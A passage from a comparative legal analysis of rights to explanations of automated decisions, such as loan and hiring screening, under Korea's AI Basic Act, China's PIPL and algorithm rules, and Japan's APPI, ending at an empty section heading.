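Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, described another gap at a seminar on 16 November. 김 (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that her main example was a financial company that screens loan applications with AI it developed itself.

The Act's duties bind only an "AI business operator", which is a company that either develops AI and provides it to others, or uses AI provided by a developer to offer AI products or services. The lender in Kang's example uses its own AI internally to screen loan applicants. It can argue that it isn't in the first group because it doesn't provide AI to anyone, and that it isn't in the second because a loan isn't an AI service and no other developer provided the AI. If both arguments succeed, the lender needn't check whether its system is high-impact, prepare an explanation plan or tell applicants that AI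 screens them.

Kang objected that applicants can't dispute a result or seek redress if they don't know that AI was involved. She asked for a clearer definition so that such lenders couldn't read the Act as exempting them, though she didn't claim that they are exempt.

The ministry's guideline gives some support to the lender's argument that it isn't an operator. As Park summarises it, the guideline leaves out businesses that use AI internally to develop their own products, as well as those that sell what the AI produced. Lee Keun-woo compares them to a bakery, which doesn't become an oven supplier by selling bread. Even if the lender did count as an operator, the decree's exception for internal use might remove its duty to notify applicants.

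The main argument against the lender is that the statute lists loan assessments as an example of high-impact AI, and it would be odd to do that and then exempt the lenders who carry them out. Articles 31 and 34 also cover services *using* high-impact AI, and a loan with automated screening could well be such a service. Park thinks the second group of operators should be read as businesses that use AI, regardless of the guidelines. But even this reading doesn't clearly cover Kang's lender, because the definition refers to AI that a developer provides, and here the lender is the developer. An amendment would settle the point more reliably than a new guideline.

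For now, a lender's duties seem to depend on how it obtained its AI.

| What the lender does | Its likely status under the ministry's guidelines | Must it notify applicants under the AI Basic Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a finished screening tool for internal use | User | No; the vendor notifies the lender |
| Retrains a general model on its own data to screen loans | Possibly a developer | Unclear, since it may not "provide" the AI |
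| Builds its own screening model | Disputed | Unclear |
| Offers applicants an AI chatbot | Provider of an AI service | Yes, about the chatbot |

A bank may therefore have to tell customers that AI is answering their questions about a loan, but not that AI rejected their application.

The credit law lets borrowers ask for an explanation of an automated credit evaluation whatever the Basic Act requires, but job applicants have no similar law. The least protected person is probably an applicant whom a recruiter rejected after giving great weight to an AI ranking. PIPA's rights don't apply because the recruiter took a real part in the decision, and under the ministry's reading of the Basic Act, only the employer is entitled to notice.

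In August, the government announced national AI ethics principles that go further than this. They call for information about the use of AI and its decision criteria, particularly where AI affects people's rights or opportunities. But the principles aren't binding (Lee, 2026, *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*).

In October, *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026) reported that a leading business federation, 한국경제인협회, had asked for 19 changes to the Act. One of its complaints was that companies face the same rules for AI they use only in-house as for AI they offer to customers. The federation therefore reads the Act as covering internal AI, while Kang, a lawyer who advises companies, worries that companies could read it as excluding such AI.

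### What companies ask the support desk

The ministry runs a support desk for businesses through the Korea Software Industry Association, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reported that the desk had received 461 online consultations by late September. Of these, 212 (46%) concerned the transparency duties in Article 31, and 117 (25%) concerned whether a system was high-impact.

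The second figure supports the view that the definition is hard to apply. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told 조 that people could reasonably disagree about what counts as a "significant impact", and that the criteria belong in binding legislation. Kang said at the November seminar that the category covers loans and hiring, but that it is uncertain whether it also covers insurance premiums, automated investment and other personnel decisions.

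The first figure is less relevant to explanations than it looks, because Article 31 also requires businesses to label what generative AI produces. 조's examples of confusion are about watermarks on such content, and many of the 212 questions may have come from companies asking how to label it. The published total doesn't separate these from questions about telling people that AI is in use.

The desk advises businesses, so its figures also can't show how many companies comply or whether any applicant received an explanation. It handles fewer than two online consultations a day, so most Korean companies that use AI have presumably never contacted it. Some will have their own sound legal advice, and others may not realise that the Act could apply to them. The desk also doesn't decide whether a system is high-impact, so companies that consult it don't get a ruling.

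### What changed in July 2026, and what may change next

The Act and its original enforcement decree took effect on 22 January, and amendments to both followed on 21 July. Some reports mistakenly date the start of Korea's AI rules to July, including 新浪网's *韩国AI监管法规正式实施，AI产业迎来大考* (2026), which reported on 21 July that the enforcement decree and supporting rules had taken effect that day. Lee Kwang-wook, another Hwawoo lawyer, describes the amendments in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026) as mainly strengthening the promotion of AI, including its adoption by the public sector. Public bodies must now consider AI products first when they buy, and the government supports groups who have difficulty using AI, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). The amendments also created a procedure for confirming that something is an AI product for public procurement, which is separate from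 the confirmation of high-impact status that dates from January.

Members of the National Assembly filed nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). The most relevant one, from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party, would classify AI as high-impact if it significantly influences job placement, the allocation of work or personnel management. It covers employees and other people who provide labour, which would probably include couriers. But the bill would only widen the category, so a courier might still get no explanation from the platform unless the Assembly also changed who owes the duties and to whom.

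Another bill, by Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party, would have developers label AI-generated content with machine-readable marks and service providers label it with marks that people can recognise. It was still pending in November. It might well resolve some of the questions the support desk receives, but it has little to do with refused loans or job applications.

The proposal that would help applicants most is in the national AI action plan. The Presidential Council on National AI Strategy, which oversees AI policy, has told the ministry to prepare amendments that protect the "affected person" instead of the "user" and that divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and businesses that use AI. The ministry has set up a task force. Park, who sits on the council and helped to develop the proposal, is unsure how much of it will be in the final bill. Park suggests requiring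 businesses that use AI to tell affected people about it, while limiting impact assessments to public bodies at first. This seems a reasonable compromise, because a notice costs a company much less than an assessment.

In November the council discussed the wider problem of overlapping AI laws. Its standing vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said that ministries would follow a common direction centred on the AI Basic Act when they write or amend their own laws, according to 조 (2026), in *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*. The media and communications regulator is also working on a separate law to protect users of AI services. Its outline deals mainly with chatbots and AI agents, according to 서 (2026), in *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽⋯챗봇 과몰입 막고 에이전트 통제권 보장*. At the same event, a lawyer proposed that companies should have to keep records of conversations, let users see them, and bear the burden of proof when a user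 claims harm. Such rights would also help a rejected applicant, but the planned law is for people who use an AI service, and someone whose application a bank screens with AI may never use one.

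## What must companies explain under Chinese law, and to whom?

Companies in China may have to give explanations to the people their software makes decisions about, to everyone who uses their services, and to the state. The PIPL gives people a right to have significant automated decisions explained. In some ways this right is wider than Korea's, but the statute doesn't list what the explanation must contain. The rules are much more specific about what companies must report to regulators.

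China has no equivalent of Korea's AI Basic Act. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* instead describes a series of measures for particular technologies, such as recommendation algorithms, generative AI and human-like AI services. The PIPL also applies whenever a company processes personal data, so a refused borrower or job applicant would normally start with that law.

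### What can the affected person demand?

Article 24 of the PIPL first requires companies to make their automated decisions transparent and the results fair, even if nobody makes a request. The rules on prices and targeted marketing also apply without a request. These duties cover decisions with small effects too, so the ban on unreasonable price differences can apply even if an app charges one customer only a few yuan more than another.

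That customer may never find out, because people usually see only their own price. Article 24 also doesn't define an unreasonable difference, so it's unclear whether a company may, for example, give discounts only to new customers. An explanation would help, but people can demand one only if the decision affects them significantly, and a price difference of a few yuan probably won't count as significant.

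The *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (translated by Creemers and Webster, 2021) grants a right to an explanation of automated decisions "with a major influence on the rights and interests of the individual", while its right to refuse applies to decisions made "solely" by automated means.

In Article 24, the word "solely" limits the right to refuse but not the right to an explanation, which suggests that people can ask for an explanation even if a human took part in the decision. In Korea, an applicant whose recruiter relied heavily on an AI ranking has no claim under PIPA, but in China the same applicant may be able to demand an explanation. The main counter-argument is that Article 73 defines automated decision-making as using computer programs to analyse or assess people *and* make decisions, which, read strictly, requires the program itself to decide.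 But that reading would make "solely" redundant, so the wider reading seems better.

As written, Article 24 also gives a stronger right to refuse than Korean law, because it has no exceptions for consent or contracts. Those exceptions take the right away from most Korean customers. In China, a borrower who ticked a box accepting automated credit checks can still demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by software alone.

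Article 24 doesn't specify what a company must do after someone refuses an automated decision, whereas a Korean controller must stop applying the decision or have a person redo it. If a lender may not decide by software alone, a human presumably has to take part, but the lender might prefer to drop the application. Article 16 stops companies from denying a service to people who withhold consent to data processing, unless the service needs the data. A borrower could argue that the same principle should protect people who refuse an automated decision, but Article 16 doesn't cover them directly.

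Article 50 requires companies to set up a convenient way for people to exercise their rights. If a company rejects a request, it must give reasons, and the person can sue. Article 50 is in a different chapter from Article 24, but it refers to people's rights in general, so it should cover requests for explanations too. People can also complain to a regulator, which must tell them the outcome.

Neither article gives the company a deadline. The PIPL requires a "timely" response when people ask to see or correct their data, but Article 24 doesn't require even that. It also doesn't specify what an explanation must contain, whereas Korean law requires four items. A lender could reply that it had considered the applicant's "overall credit situation" and call that an explanation. In *Perfection of the Rights Confrontation Mechanism of Automatic Decision-making*, Niu and Chen (2024) reasonably criticise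 Article 24 for its vague concepts and lack of procedural remedies.

Companies may also try to withhold details as trade secrets. New trade secret regulations, which took effect on 1 June 2026, expressly protect data and algorithms for the first time (Zhang, 2026, *Data, algorithms added to trade secret regulations*). Zhang links them to growing competition in AI, so the government probably had rival companies in mind rather than refused borrowers, but a lender could still cite them to withhold its criteria. The PIPL makes no exception to Article 24 for trade secrets, but it also has no procedure like the European one for deciding how much the person may see.

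### Which effects are significant?

Article 24 refers to a person's rights and *interests*, which is wider than the rights and duties in the Korean text. A job applicant has no right to the job but surely has an interest in it, so a rejection should fall under the Chinese law more easily than under the Korean one.

Niu and Chen read "major influence" more narrowly, as a substantive negative effect on the person's rights and duties. Leaving out positive effects seems harmless, since few people would ask why they got a loan. But requiring an effect on rights and duties would recreate the problem job applicants face in Korea, and it doesn't match the wording of the statute. Chen works at a court in Shanghai, which makes the reading more interesting, though an academic article doesn't bind any judge.

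Niu and Chen read the law more generously on user profiles, which they think can rest on data about similar people as well as on data about the person. If a lender refuses a courier a loan because earlier borrowers who delivered food in the same district repaid late, an accurate explanation would have to mention that group, because nothing in the courier's own record led to the refusal. Niu and Chen also think the fairness requirement obliges companies to carry out reasonable analysis when they process data.

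### Before or after the decision?

English translations of Article 24 differ on when people can refuse an automated decision. In Prighter's version, they can reject "the decision made", which suggests that they object after software has turned them down. In China Daily's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), which presents the National People's Congress's English text, they can refuse the company "for making the decision only through automated decision making". The Chinese wording is closer to this version, because it lets the person refuse the act of deciding by software alone. A loan applicant could therefore ask for a human before the lender decides.

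An applicant who misses that chance should probably still be able to refuse afterwards, because software often decides within seconds of an application and a right that lapsed so quickly would be almost useless. But the law doesn't settle whether the decision stays in effect in the meantime.

A company can give only a general explanation before it makes a decision, but afterwards it can also explain the individual decision.

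There are two decent arguments that Article 24 requires an individual explanation after the decision. First, a general explanation in advance would add little to what other articles already require. Article 17 requires a company to notify people of its purposes and methods before it starts handling their personal data, and Article 48 lets anyone ask the company to explain its rules for handling that data. Second, Article 24 applies to decisions that significantly affect a person, and that effect is easier to judge once the decision has been made.

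The argument for an earlier explanation is that people need one to use their right to refuse in time. China Daily's translation gives this some support, since it covers decisions that "may have" a significant impact, but the Chinese text has no word for "may". A company would have little basis for claiming that an early explanation was impossible, because Article 55 requires it to assess the impact on people before it uses their data for automated decisions. It should therefore already know roughly how the system could affect them.

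The two explanations serve different purposes, and Article 24 doesn't prevent people from asking for both. The larger problem is that people may not know a decision was automated. Article 17 requires a company's notice to cover its methods of handling data, but doesn't specifically require it to mention automated decisions.

### What does the 2025 national standard add?

A national standard, *GB/T 45392-2025* by Hong, Tian, Ge and colleagues (2025), now goes into more detail, setting security requirements for automated decisions based on personal information. China's market regulator and its standards agency issued it on 28 March 2025. It took effect on 1 October 2025 along with five other cybersecurity standards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *6 cybersecurity national standards covering operational security and automated decision-making* (2025).

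The standard divides an automated decision into two steps. In the first, "feature generation", a program works out something about a person from their data, such as how creditworthy they are. In the second, it uses the result to decide. This division was the central issue in the SCHUFA case. The Chinese standard has requirements for both steps, so a company that only supplies scores would find it hard to argue that the standard does not cover it.

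The standard treats notice before a decision separately from the protection of people's rights in decision-making. This fits the view that people should get general information first and can then make claims about their own case. It also covers human intervention, impact assessments and the technical documents that developers should keep. Good documents also make it easier for a company to explain a result months later.

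The standard also has special requirements for areas including educational and job opportunities, credit and insurance, eligibility for welfare, labour relations and marketing. MLex's *China sets security standards for automated decision-making using personal data* (2025) also lists children and the elderly. The list covers most of the decisions that people are likely to want explained, whereas Article 24 names only marketing and trade.

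However, the standard is only a recommendation, as the "T" in GB/T indicates, so a borrower who is refused a loan can't base a claim on it alone. Wang Menglu (2024) writes in *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China* that earlier standards for algorithms also guide companies but don't bind them. One of these, from the central bank in 2021, sets out how to evaluate whether financial algorithms are explainable, secure and accurate.

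Recommended standards can still be very influential. Li, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, explains that many of the PIPL's provisions are so general that businesses, and even regulators, use national standards as a reference for what compliance means. Gong, Luo and Dong (2025), in *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection*, likewise describe the new standard as guidance for meeting legal obligations. The standard's scope clause also provides for regulators and outside assessors to use it in supervising companies. A regulator judging whether a two-line explanation satisfied Article 24 would probably consult the standard.

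Large companies helped to write the standard, so they would find it awkward to dismiss it as unrealistic. The drafting organisations include Ant, Alibaba, Baidu, Douyin and the companies behind the delivery platform Meituan and the ride-hailing service Didi, as well as universities and law firms. The companies' involvement may also have made the requirements less strict.

The standards committee is now revising the older and broader 2020 specification on personal information security. According to Li, the draft of 17 June 2026 would restrict profiling and automated decision-making and cover connections between company software and large language models. The consultation ended on 16 August.

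### Does Article 24 bind public bodies?

Wang Xixin (2026), a law professor at Peking University, argues in *China* that the PIPL's rules on automated decisions also apply to public bodies. Article 33 applies the law to state bodies except where its special section on them provides otherwise, and that section has no rule on automated decisions. Wang concludes that public bodies owe people the same transparency, fairness and explanations as companies do, and that people can refuse a decision in which no human took part.

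This is a natural reading of the text. If an agency's system refused someone a permit, this reading would give them a claim that they probably wouldn't have under Korea's PIPA.

Using the right to an explanation against a state body would be much harder. Under Article 35, state bodies needn't notify people about data processing if this would impede their duties, so an applicant may not learn enough to make a request. If a state body breaks the law, it is up to superior bodies or the data protection authorities to order a correction under Article 68. Wang knows of no case in which a citizen has sued the government over an automated administrative decision.

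Wang's main example is a 2022 scandal in Henan province. Local officials restricted the movement of people planning to protest over a banking fraud by turning their COVID-19 health codes red. The authorities demoted only a few low-ranking officials, and Wang writes that this left the impression that the PIPL was more or less powerless against the state. The people affected hardly needed a technical explanation of their red codes, and the case shows how little a right to one may help when officials deliberately misuse a system.

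### What must companies tell all their users?

Four government departments led by the CAC issued the rules on recommendation algorithms that have applied since March 2022. Besides news feeds and shopping recommendations, the rules cover search filters, rankings and "dispatching and decision-making" algorithms (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Creemers and Webster, 2022), so they can apply to a delivery platform that assigns orders. They apply when a company uses such an algorithm to provide information to users of an internet service, so they probably don't cover a bank's internal credit model, which provides information to the bank rather than to users.

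Under Article 16, a company must clearly notify users that it uses these algorithms and publish their basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms "in a suitable manner". This explanation is general, so a video app might comply by stating that it ranks clips by what a user has watched and how long similar users watched them. The Korean rules require a little more, because the Chinese article doesn't mention data and lets companies choose the form.

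Another article encourages, but doesn't require, companies to make their rules for searching, ranking and displaying content more transparent and easier to understand. Wang Menglu considers the weak transparency principle one of the regime's main problems and suggests adding audits of algorithms. An audit could test whether a published description is true, which readers can't do themselves.

Article 17 requires a company to offer users a version that doesn't target their personal characteristics, or an easy way to switch the recommendations off. If a user switches them off, the company must stop them immediately. It must also let users choose or delete the tags it uses to target them. Users have to see a tag to delete it, so this is a modest kind of individual explanation. Someone who finds the tag "new parent" in an app's settings learns what the company has inferred and can delete the tag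 if it is wrong.

An earlier draft would also have barred companies from using discriminatory or biased tags. According to Creemers and Webster, the final version dropped that language. It still bans tags based on unlawful or harmful keywords.

The option to turn off a platform's algorithm works well for people who dislike their video feed. It doesn't help couriers, who need the algorithm to receive any orders, or sellers whose shops have dropped to the bottom of the search results, because both need to know what went wrong.

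Under the last paragraph of Article 17, a company that uses algorithms in a way that has a major influence on users' rights and interests must explain itself and bear liability. The duty doesn't depend on a request, so in theory the platform should explain without being asked. But the Chinese text requires it to explain "according to law", which may only refer back to Article 24 of the PIPL. If so, Article 17 gives the courier nothing new. It would be more useful if it required platforms to send an explanation with every suspension, which it doesn't.

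Users can also challenge a result, such as a courier's suspension. Companies must provide a convenient channel for appeals and complaints, set out the procedure and the time limits for answering, and report the outcome. Each company sets its own time limits, and the article does not require companies to give reasons or have a person review the appeal.

### What do the rules add for workers and shoppers?

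The rules on recommendation algorithms include an article on platforms that assign work. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces it to a piece of journalism that drew on research by Chinese sociologists of labour and caused a public outcry against the companies and technologies responsible. Provisions on scheduling workers followed within a year.

Under Article 20, platforms must protect workers' pay and rest, and must develop suitable algorithms for assigning orders, calculating pay, setting working hours, and rewarding and penalising workers. A courier whose app allows too little time for each delivery could use the article to object to the time limit without first finding out how the app calculated it. But the article doesn't require the platform to tell couriers how it sets pay or why it penalised one of them.

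Couriers would have to rely on the general duties to users instead. They seem to count as users, because the article on workers is in the chapter on protecting users' rights, together with the articles on children, the elderly and consumers. A platform might still object that couriers are workers and that only its customers are users.

The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security published draft rules on 8 October 2026 to protect couriers, ride-hailing drivers and livestreamers, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig Workers, Regulate Platform Algorithms*. The draft has 54 articles and would be the first set of Chinese regulations specifically for these workers. The CAC already has a "negative list" for the algorithms of food delivery and similar platforms, and reported its first results in May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace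 Administration of China published results from implementing negative list of algorithms* (2026).

For shoppers, Article 21 repeats the PIPL's ban on unreasonable differences in prices and terms, and specifies that companies may not base such differences on people's preferences or trading habits. This makes the ban easier to apply when, for example, an app charges a customer more because they never compare prices. But the customer would still need evidence, and the article doesn't oblige the company to explain a price. In late 2025, the CAC and two other agencies issued further platform rules that appear to deal with pricing (Bird & Bird, *China TMT*, 2025).

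### What must companies tell the state?

The same rules on recommendation algorithms contain the duty of algorithm filing. It applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means services that can influence what many people think or do. Within 10 working days of starting such a service, the provider must submit:

- its name, the form of the service and the field in which it uses the algorithm;
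- the type of algorithm;
- a report assessing its own algorithm;
- the text it intends to publish.

The provider must report any later change within 10 working days. If the documents are complete, the authorities must register the filing within 30 working days, issue a number and publish it. The provider then displays the number in its app or on its website, with a link to the published information. As written, the filing articles allow the authorities to refuse to register incomplete documents but don't require them to judge whether the public description is clear or useful.

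The authorities receive the company's self-assessment of its algorithm, while users get a text that the company wrote for publication. Officials can learn more through security assessments and inspections, in which companies must provide technical support and data. The officials must keep any commercial secrets they learn confidential. A regulator might well use this information to investigate a courier's complaint about a platform, but it has no duty to share the information with the courier.

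The filing criterion reflects concern about public opinion rather than harm to individuals. A news app with millions of readers clearly has to file. A lender's scoring model may decide whether thousands of people can buy a home, but it doesn't spread information or mobilise anyone, so the lender probably doesn't have to file.

Regulators can also learn about such models from the impact assessment that the PIPL requires before a company starts making automated decisions. The assessment must cover whether the processing is lawful and necessary, how it affects people's rights and interests, and whether the safeguards suit the risk. Companies must keep the report for at least three years, and regulators can inspect their records. The PIPL doesn't require companies to publish the report or show it to the people affected, which is a pity because a summary of it would often be a better general explanation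 than a privacy policy.

### What do the generative AI measures require?

The 2023 measures on generative AI also require providers to cooperate when regulators inspect their services. If asked, providers must explain where their training data came from, what types of data it includes, how people labelled it and how the algorithms work (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023, English version in AGORA, an online collection of AI rules). Services with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilisation also need a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The measures refer to the filing procedure for recommendation algorithms, under which companies file after launch, though in practice regulators may expect more before a model's release.

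Users are entitled to much less. A provider must disclose whom its service is for and what they can use it for, and take effective steps to make the service more transparent. It must also set up an easy way to complain, publish the procedure and time limits, and report the outcome. Users who think a service breaks the rules can also complain to the authorities.

None of the measures' 24 articles gives users a right to the reasons for an output. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that their rash is harmless, they can complain, and the provider must tell them the outcome. The provider could reply that it had corrected the problem, without explaining why the model got it wrong. This is partly understandable for a large model, since the provider may not know the reason either. But the provider could tell the user whether the model had searched for medical sources, and the measures don't require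 it to do so.

The PIPL still applies when people lose a loan or a job because of generative AI. If a lender lets a language model assess an applicant's documents and refuse the loan, the refusal is an automated decision about a person, and the applicant can demand an explanation under Article 24. A chatbot's answer to a question usually isn't such a decision.

The generative AI measures exempt purely internal use, so an employer that screens CVs with its own model has no duties under them. But Article 24 of the PIPL applies to any controller that makes automated decisions with personal data, whoever built the software and whether or not it is offered to the public. The Korean dispute over whether a lender can avoid the AI Basic Act by developing its own AI therefore has no close parallel in the PIPL.

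### What has changed since 2025?

Most of the recent changes strengthen supervision or protect users of particular services. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 with a general clause on AI. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, the clause commits the government to better ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety oversight, and may lead to further regulation. Because the commitment is the government's, it doesn't entitle a refused borrower to anything from a bank.

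In April, the CAC and four other authorities adopted measures on AI services that imitate human interaction (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China and four co-issuing authorities adopted interim measures*, 2026). The measures include some user rights, which could matter to someone with an AI companion but not to someone refused a loan.

On 3 July, the CAC proposed a larger reform that would expand the basic rules for internet information services from 27 articles to 94. MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026) describes the draft as a single framework that would absorb duties from dozens of separate rules, including those on recommendation algorithms and generative AI. According to the CAC's notice, this is the second round of consultation, following comments on an earlier version and the changes to the Cybersecurity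 Law. The CAC asked for responses by 2 August.

Putting the duties in one place could help users find out what a platform must do for them. It would probably help borrowers and job applicants less, because the draft regulates internet information services, and a bank or employer that runs a scoring model internally may not be providing one. Borrowers and applicants would still depend on Article 24, and a short implementing rule on what an explanation must contain and when it is due would help them more than the other 94 articles.

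## What does Japan require without a right to an explanation?

Japan's APPI gives people no right to an explanation of an automated decision, such as software refusing a loan application, and no right to refuse such a decision. The amendment of July 2026 added neither right. In China, the loan applicant could cite Article 24 of the PIPL. People in Japan can find out what a lender uses their data for, see the data and have factual mistakes corrected. Public bodies and the largest online platforms must give reasons for some decisions, but most other companies only have government guidelines to follow.

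### Why does the 2026 amendment contain no rule on profiling?

The Japanese debate has focused more on profiling than on automated decisions. Profiling means analysing people's data to infer or evaluate something else about them, such as how likely they are to repay a loan. A rule on profiling could cover a credit score even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

In late 2024, staff of the PPC, Japan's privacy regulator, interviewed 11 experts and 17 organisations, mostly business and consumer groups. Many of them wanted some kind of rule on profiling, according to the PPC secretariat's summary, *ヒアリングの概要について* (2024). They disagreed about whether it should cover the data that goes into the program, the program itself or the use of the results. Some suggested banning certain kinds of profiling, such as profiling that exploits people's psychological weaknesses.

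The APPI is based on the idea that companies will publish what they use data for, and that individuals will monitor them and object if something is wrong. The interview participants broadly agreed that this is unrealistic, because individuals know much less than companies and have less bargaining power. Some thought that experts who read the published purposes do part of the monitoring for everyone else.

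Even so, in *今後の検討の進め方について*, the PPC (2025) listed profiling, along with data portability, as a subject for later discussion rather than a point for the amendment. A year later, its policy for the amendment, *制度改正方針* (2026), named two topics for further study, and profiling wasn't one of them. A likely reason is that the government was pushing to make data easier to use, and a new restriction would have complicated that.

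Parliament passed the government's bill as drafted, according to *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の成立のご報告* by the lawyer 渡邉 (2026). An article-by-article table of the bill in One Asia Lawyers' *Overview and Key Points of the Amendments to the APPI* (2026) lists no right to an explanation and no right to refuse an automated decision. In non-binding resolutions, committees of both houses asked the government to keep studying how to regulate profiling, in light of foreign laws, because they were concerned that companies can now infer sensitive facts, such as people's beliefs, from what they browse and buy. The resolutions show that the legislators knew they had left the question open. 渡邉 expects it to be a major issue at the law's next three-yearly review.

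### What did the amendment change?

The amendment mainly relaxes the rules on consent. At present, a company generally needs people's consent to pass their data to another company or to acquire sensitive data about them. Under the amendment, it does not need consent to share personal data, or to collect sensitive data that is already public, if the data is used only to produce statistics or something comparable, including some AI development. The companies must publish what they are doing, agree on it in writing if they share data, and not use the data for anything else. Ishikawa, Kawai and Hattori (2026), in *Japan*, compare the plan to the EU's Digital Omnibus.

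The government told parliament that this exception doesn't cover scoring individuals. A bank and a phone company could therefore pool customer records to study how late phone payments relate to loan defaults, but the bank couldn't use the phone company's records to score a particular applicant. It is less clear whether the bank could train a model on the pooled records and then run it on data the applicant supplied. The law firm One Asia Lawyers advises companies to wait for the rules defining which AI development qualifies. The PPC had a draft overview of the planned orders and rules by late August.

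Companies will also need less consent to share data when the person obviously wants it shared, as when a booking site gives a guest's name to a hotel. A vendor that only processes data as instructed will be exempt from most duties under the APPI, so a borrower with a complaint would usually have to take it to the lender.

Under the current law, people need a specific ground to make a company stop using their data. The amendment removes this requirement for the data of children under 16 and for facial and similar biometric data that companies can collect without people noticing. A shop whose cameras recognise regular customers will have to publish who runs the system, why, and how to object, and a customer can then ask the shop to stop using their facial data.

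This is the closest the amendment comes to a right to refuse profiling, but Baker McKenzie describe exceptions, including one for children's data collected with a guardian's consent. A tutoring company that predicts pupils' exam results could therefore get a parent's consent when the child enrols and keep its predictions. Korean companies can avoid refusals in a similar way. The right also stops only the use of data and doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider a decision they have already made.

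The amendment also introduces administrative fines but keeps the APPI's basic structure. Nakazaki, in *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses*, calls it a targeted reform and notes that it doesn't adopt the GDPR's requirement of a legal ground for all processing. PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* says foreign companies must also comply if they handle data about people in Japan to offer them goods or services. Some provisions, including ones on penalties, take effect on 17 January 2027, according to 渡邉's *令和8年改正個人情報保護法の公布* (2026).

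### What can a refused borrower do under the APPI?

Suppose a lender's software turns down a freelance designer. The designer can start with the lender's privacy policy, because Articles 17 and 21 require companies to specify why they use personal data and to make this known. Under the PPC's guidelines, a company that analyses data to work out people's behaviour or interests must describe the purpose clearly enough for them to foresee the analysis, so "to improve our services" would be too vague. One of the PPC's examples is a company that calculates credit scores from records of people's behaviour and passes the scores on.

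The designer can therefore learn that the lender scores applicants, but probably not how. The lender doesn't have to publish its main criteria, as a Korean company must, or disclose that software alone makes the decision. The duty is still useful, because using data beyond the stated purpose normally requires consent. If the policy doesn't mention scoring, the designer has a reason to complain.

Next, the designer can ask for a copy of the data under Article 33. The PPC counts evaluations of a person as personal information, so the copy should in principle include the score. But the lender can refuse if disclosure could seriously interfere with its business. The PPC gives the example of an examining body that would have to disclose all its marking data. A lender could argue that a detailed breakdown would help people cheat. If the lender refuses, it only has to try to explain why.

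If the data shows that the lender recorded the designer as unemployed, the designer can demand a correction under Article 34. This right covers only facts, so the designer can't use it to change a low score that seems too harsh. The APPI doesn't require the lender to reassess the application after a correction, though a sensible lender would probably do so if the mistake was obvious. Korea's credit law, by contrast, lets people ask for a recalculation.

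The designer could also ask the lender to stop using the data. According to Chambers, the grounds in Article 35 include illegal handling, data the company no longer needs, and possible harm to the person's rights or legitimate interests. The last ground might cover an unfair score. However, the lender can take other protective measures if stopping would be too costly or difficult. Even a successful request wouldn't help much, since a lender is unlikely to approve a loan without data on the applicant.

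People can enforce these rights in court if the company hasn't complied within two weeks of the request. But the rights cover only the data, not the decision, so a designer whose data is accurate could use all of them and still not know why the lender refused.

The APPI is also unclear about sensitive facts that a company infers. A company needs consent to acquire someone's medical history, for example, but it might infer from shopping records that the person has diabetes. Lawyers disagree about whether this counts as acquiring the information, according to *人材評価におけるAIプロファイリングの活用* (高野, Bain, 樟 and colleagues, 2026). If it doesn't, the company can make the inference without consent, and the person may never find out.

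Article 19 forbids companies to use personal information in ways that could encourage unlawful or unjust acts. The PPC's examples include an employer that illegally discriminates between applicants because of their sex or nationality. But an applicant who suspects discrimination would have to prove it without a right to see how the employer's software works.

### When must public bodies give reasons?

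People refused by a public body are in a much better position. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1993, agencies must set criteria for deciding applications and, in most cases, make them public. They must also give reasons when they refuse an application, impose a penalty or withdraw a right. These duties apply whether an official or a computer made the decision.

The courts enforce the duty. In 2011 the Supreme Court cancelled the withdrawal of an architect's licence because the notice gave the facts and the legal provisions but did not explain how the ministry had applied its published criteria. By this standard, a notice stating only that software had given the architect a high risk score would be far too little.

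*デジタル技術を活用した行政に関する法的課題の調査研究* (Institute of Administrative Management, 2024) looked at how this duty would work with AI. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications commissioned the report, and a panel of six professors discussed the issues. The report found that Japan, unlike Germany, Korea or Canada, had no rules specifically on automated administrative decisions. Agencies were already using AI to pick out tax returns that probably understate income, select parcels for customs inspection, judge the risk of child abuse and match children with nurseries. Most of these systems assisted officials rather than replacing them.

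The panel's most useful point is the distinction between a cause and a reason. Tools for explaining AI can show which inputs led to an output, while the law requires an agency to show why its decision is right. For example, a tool might find that a family's postcode and the mother's working hours did most to lower the family's priority for a nursery place. A reason would be that the city gives priority to parents who both work full time, and this mother works two days a week. The family can check and dispute this reason. The postcode may have affected the result without justifying it, and an accurate technical explanation would then reveal a problem with the city's decision.

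The panel concluded that agencies will have to give reasons in some form, and that an official should be involved at least by the end of the process. It thought that publishing an algorithm in advance works for systems that follow fixed rules but not for machine learning, because even experts can't predict from the code what a machine-learning system will do. It recommended keeping records of those systems and checking their results afterwards. If trade secrets prevent an agency from publishing the algorithm, it could at least publish the system's name, supplier and version, an idea from a bill in Washington State.

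The duty to give reasons applies to formal decisions, not to the steps before them. If software selects a taxpayer for an audit, the taxpayer can't use the Administrative Procedure Act to demand the reason, even though an audit can take a small business weeks of work.

### Which platforms must explain their rankings?

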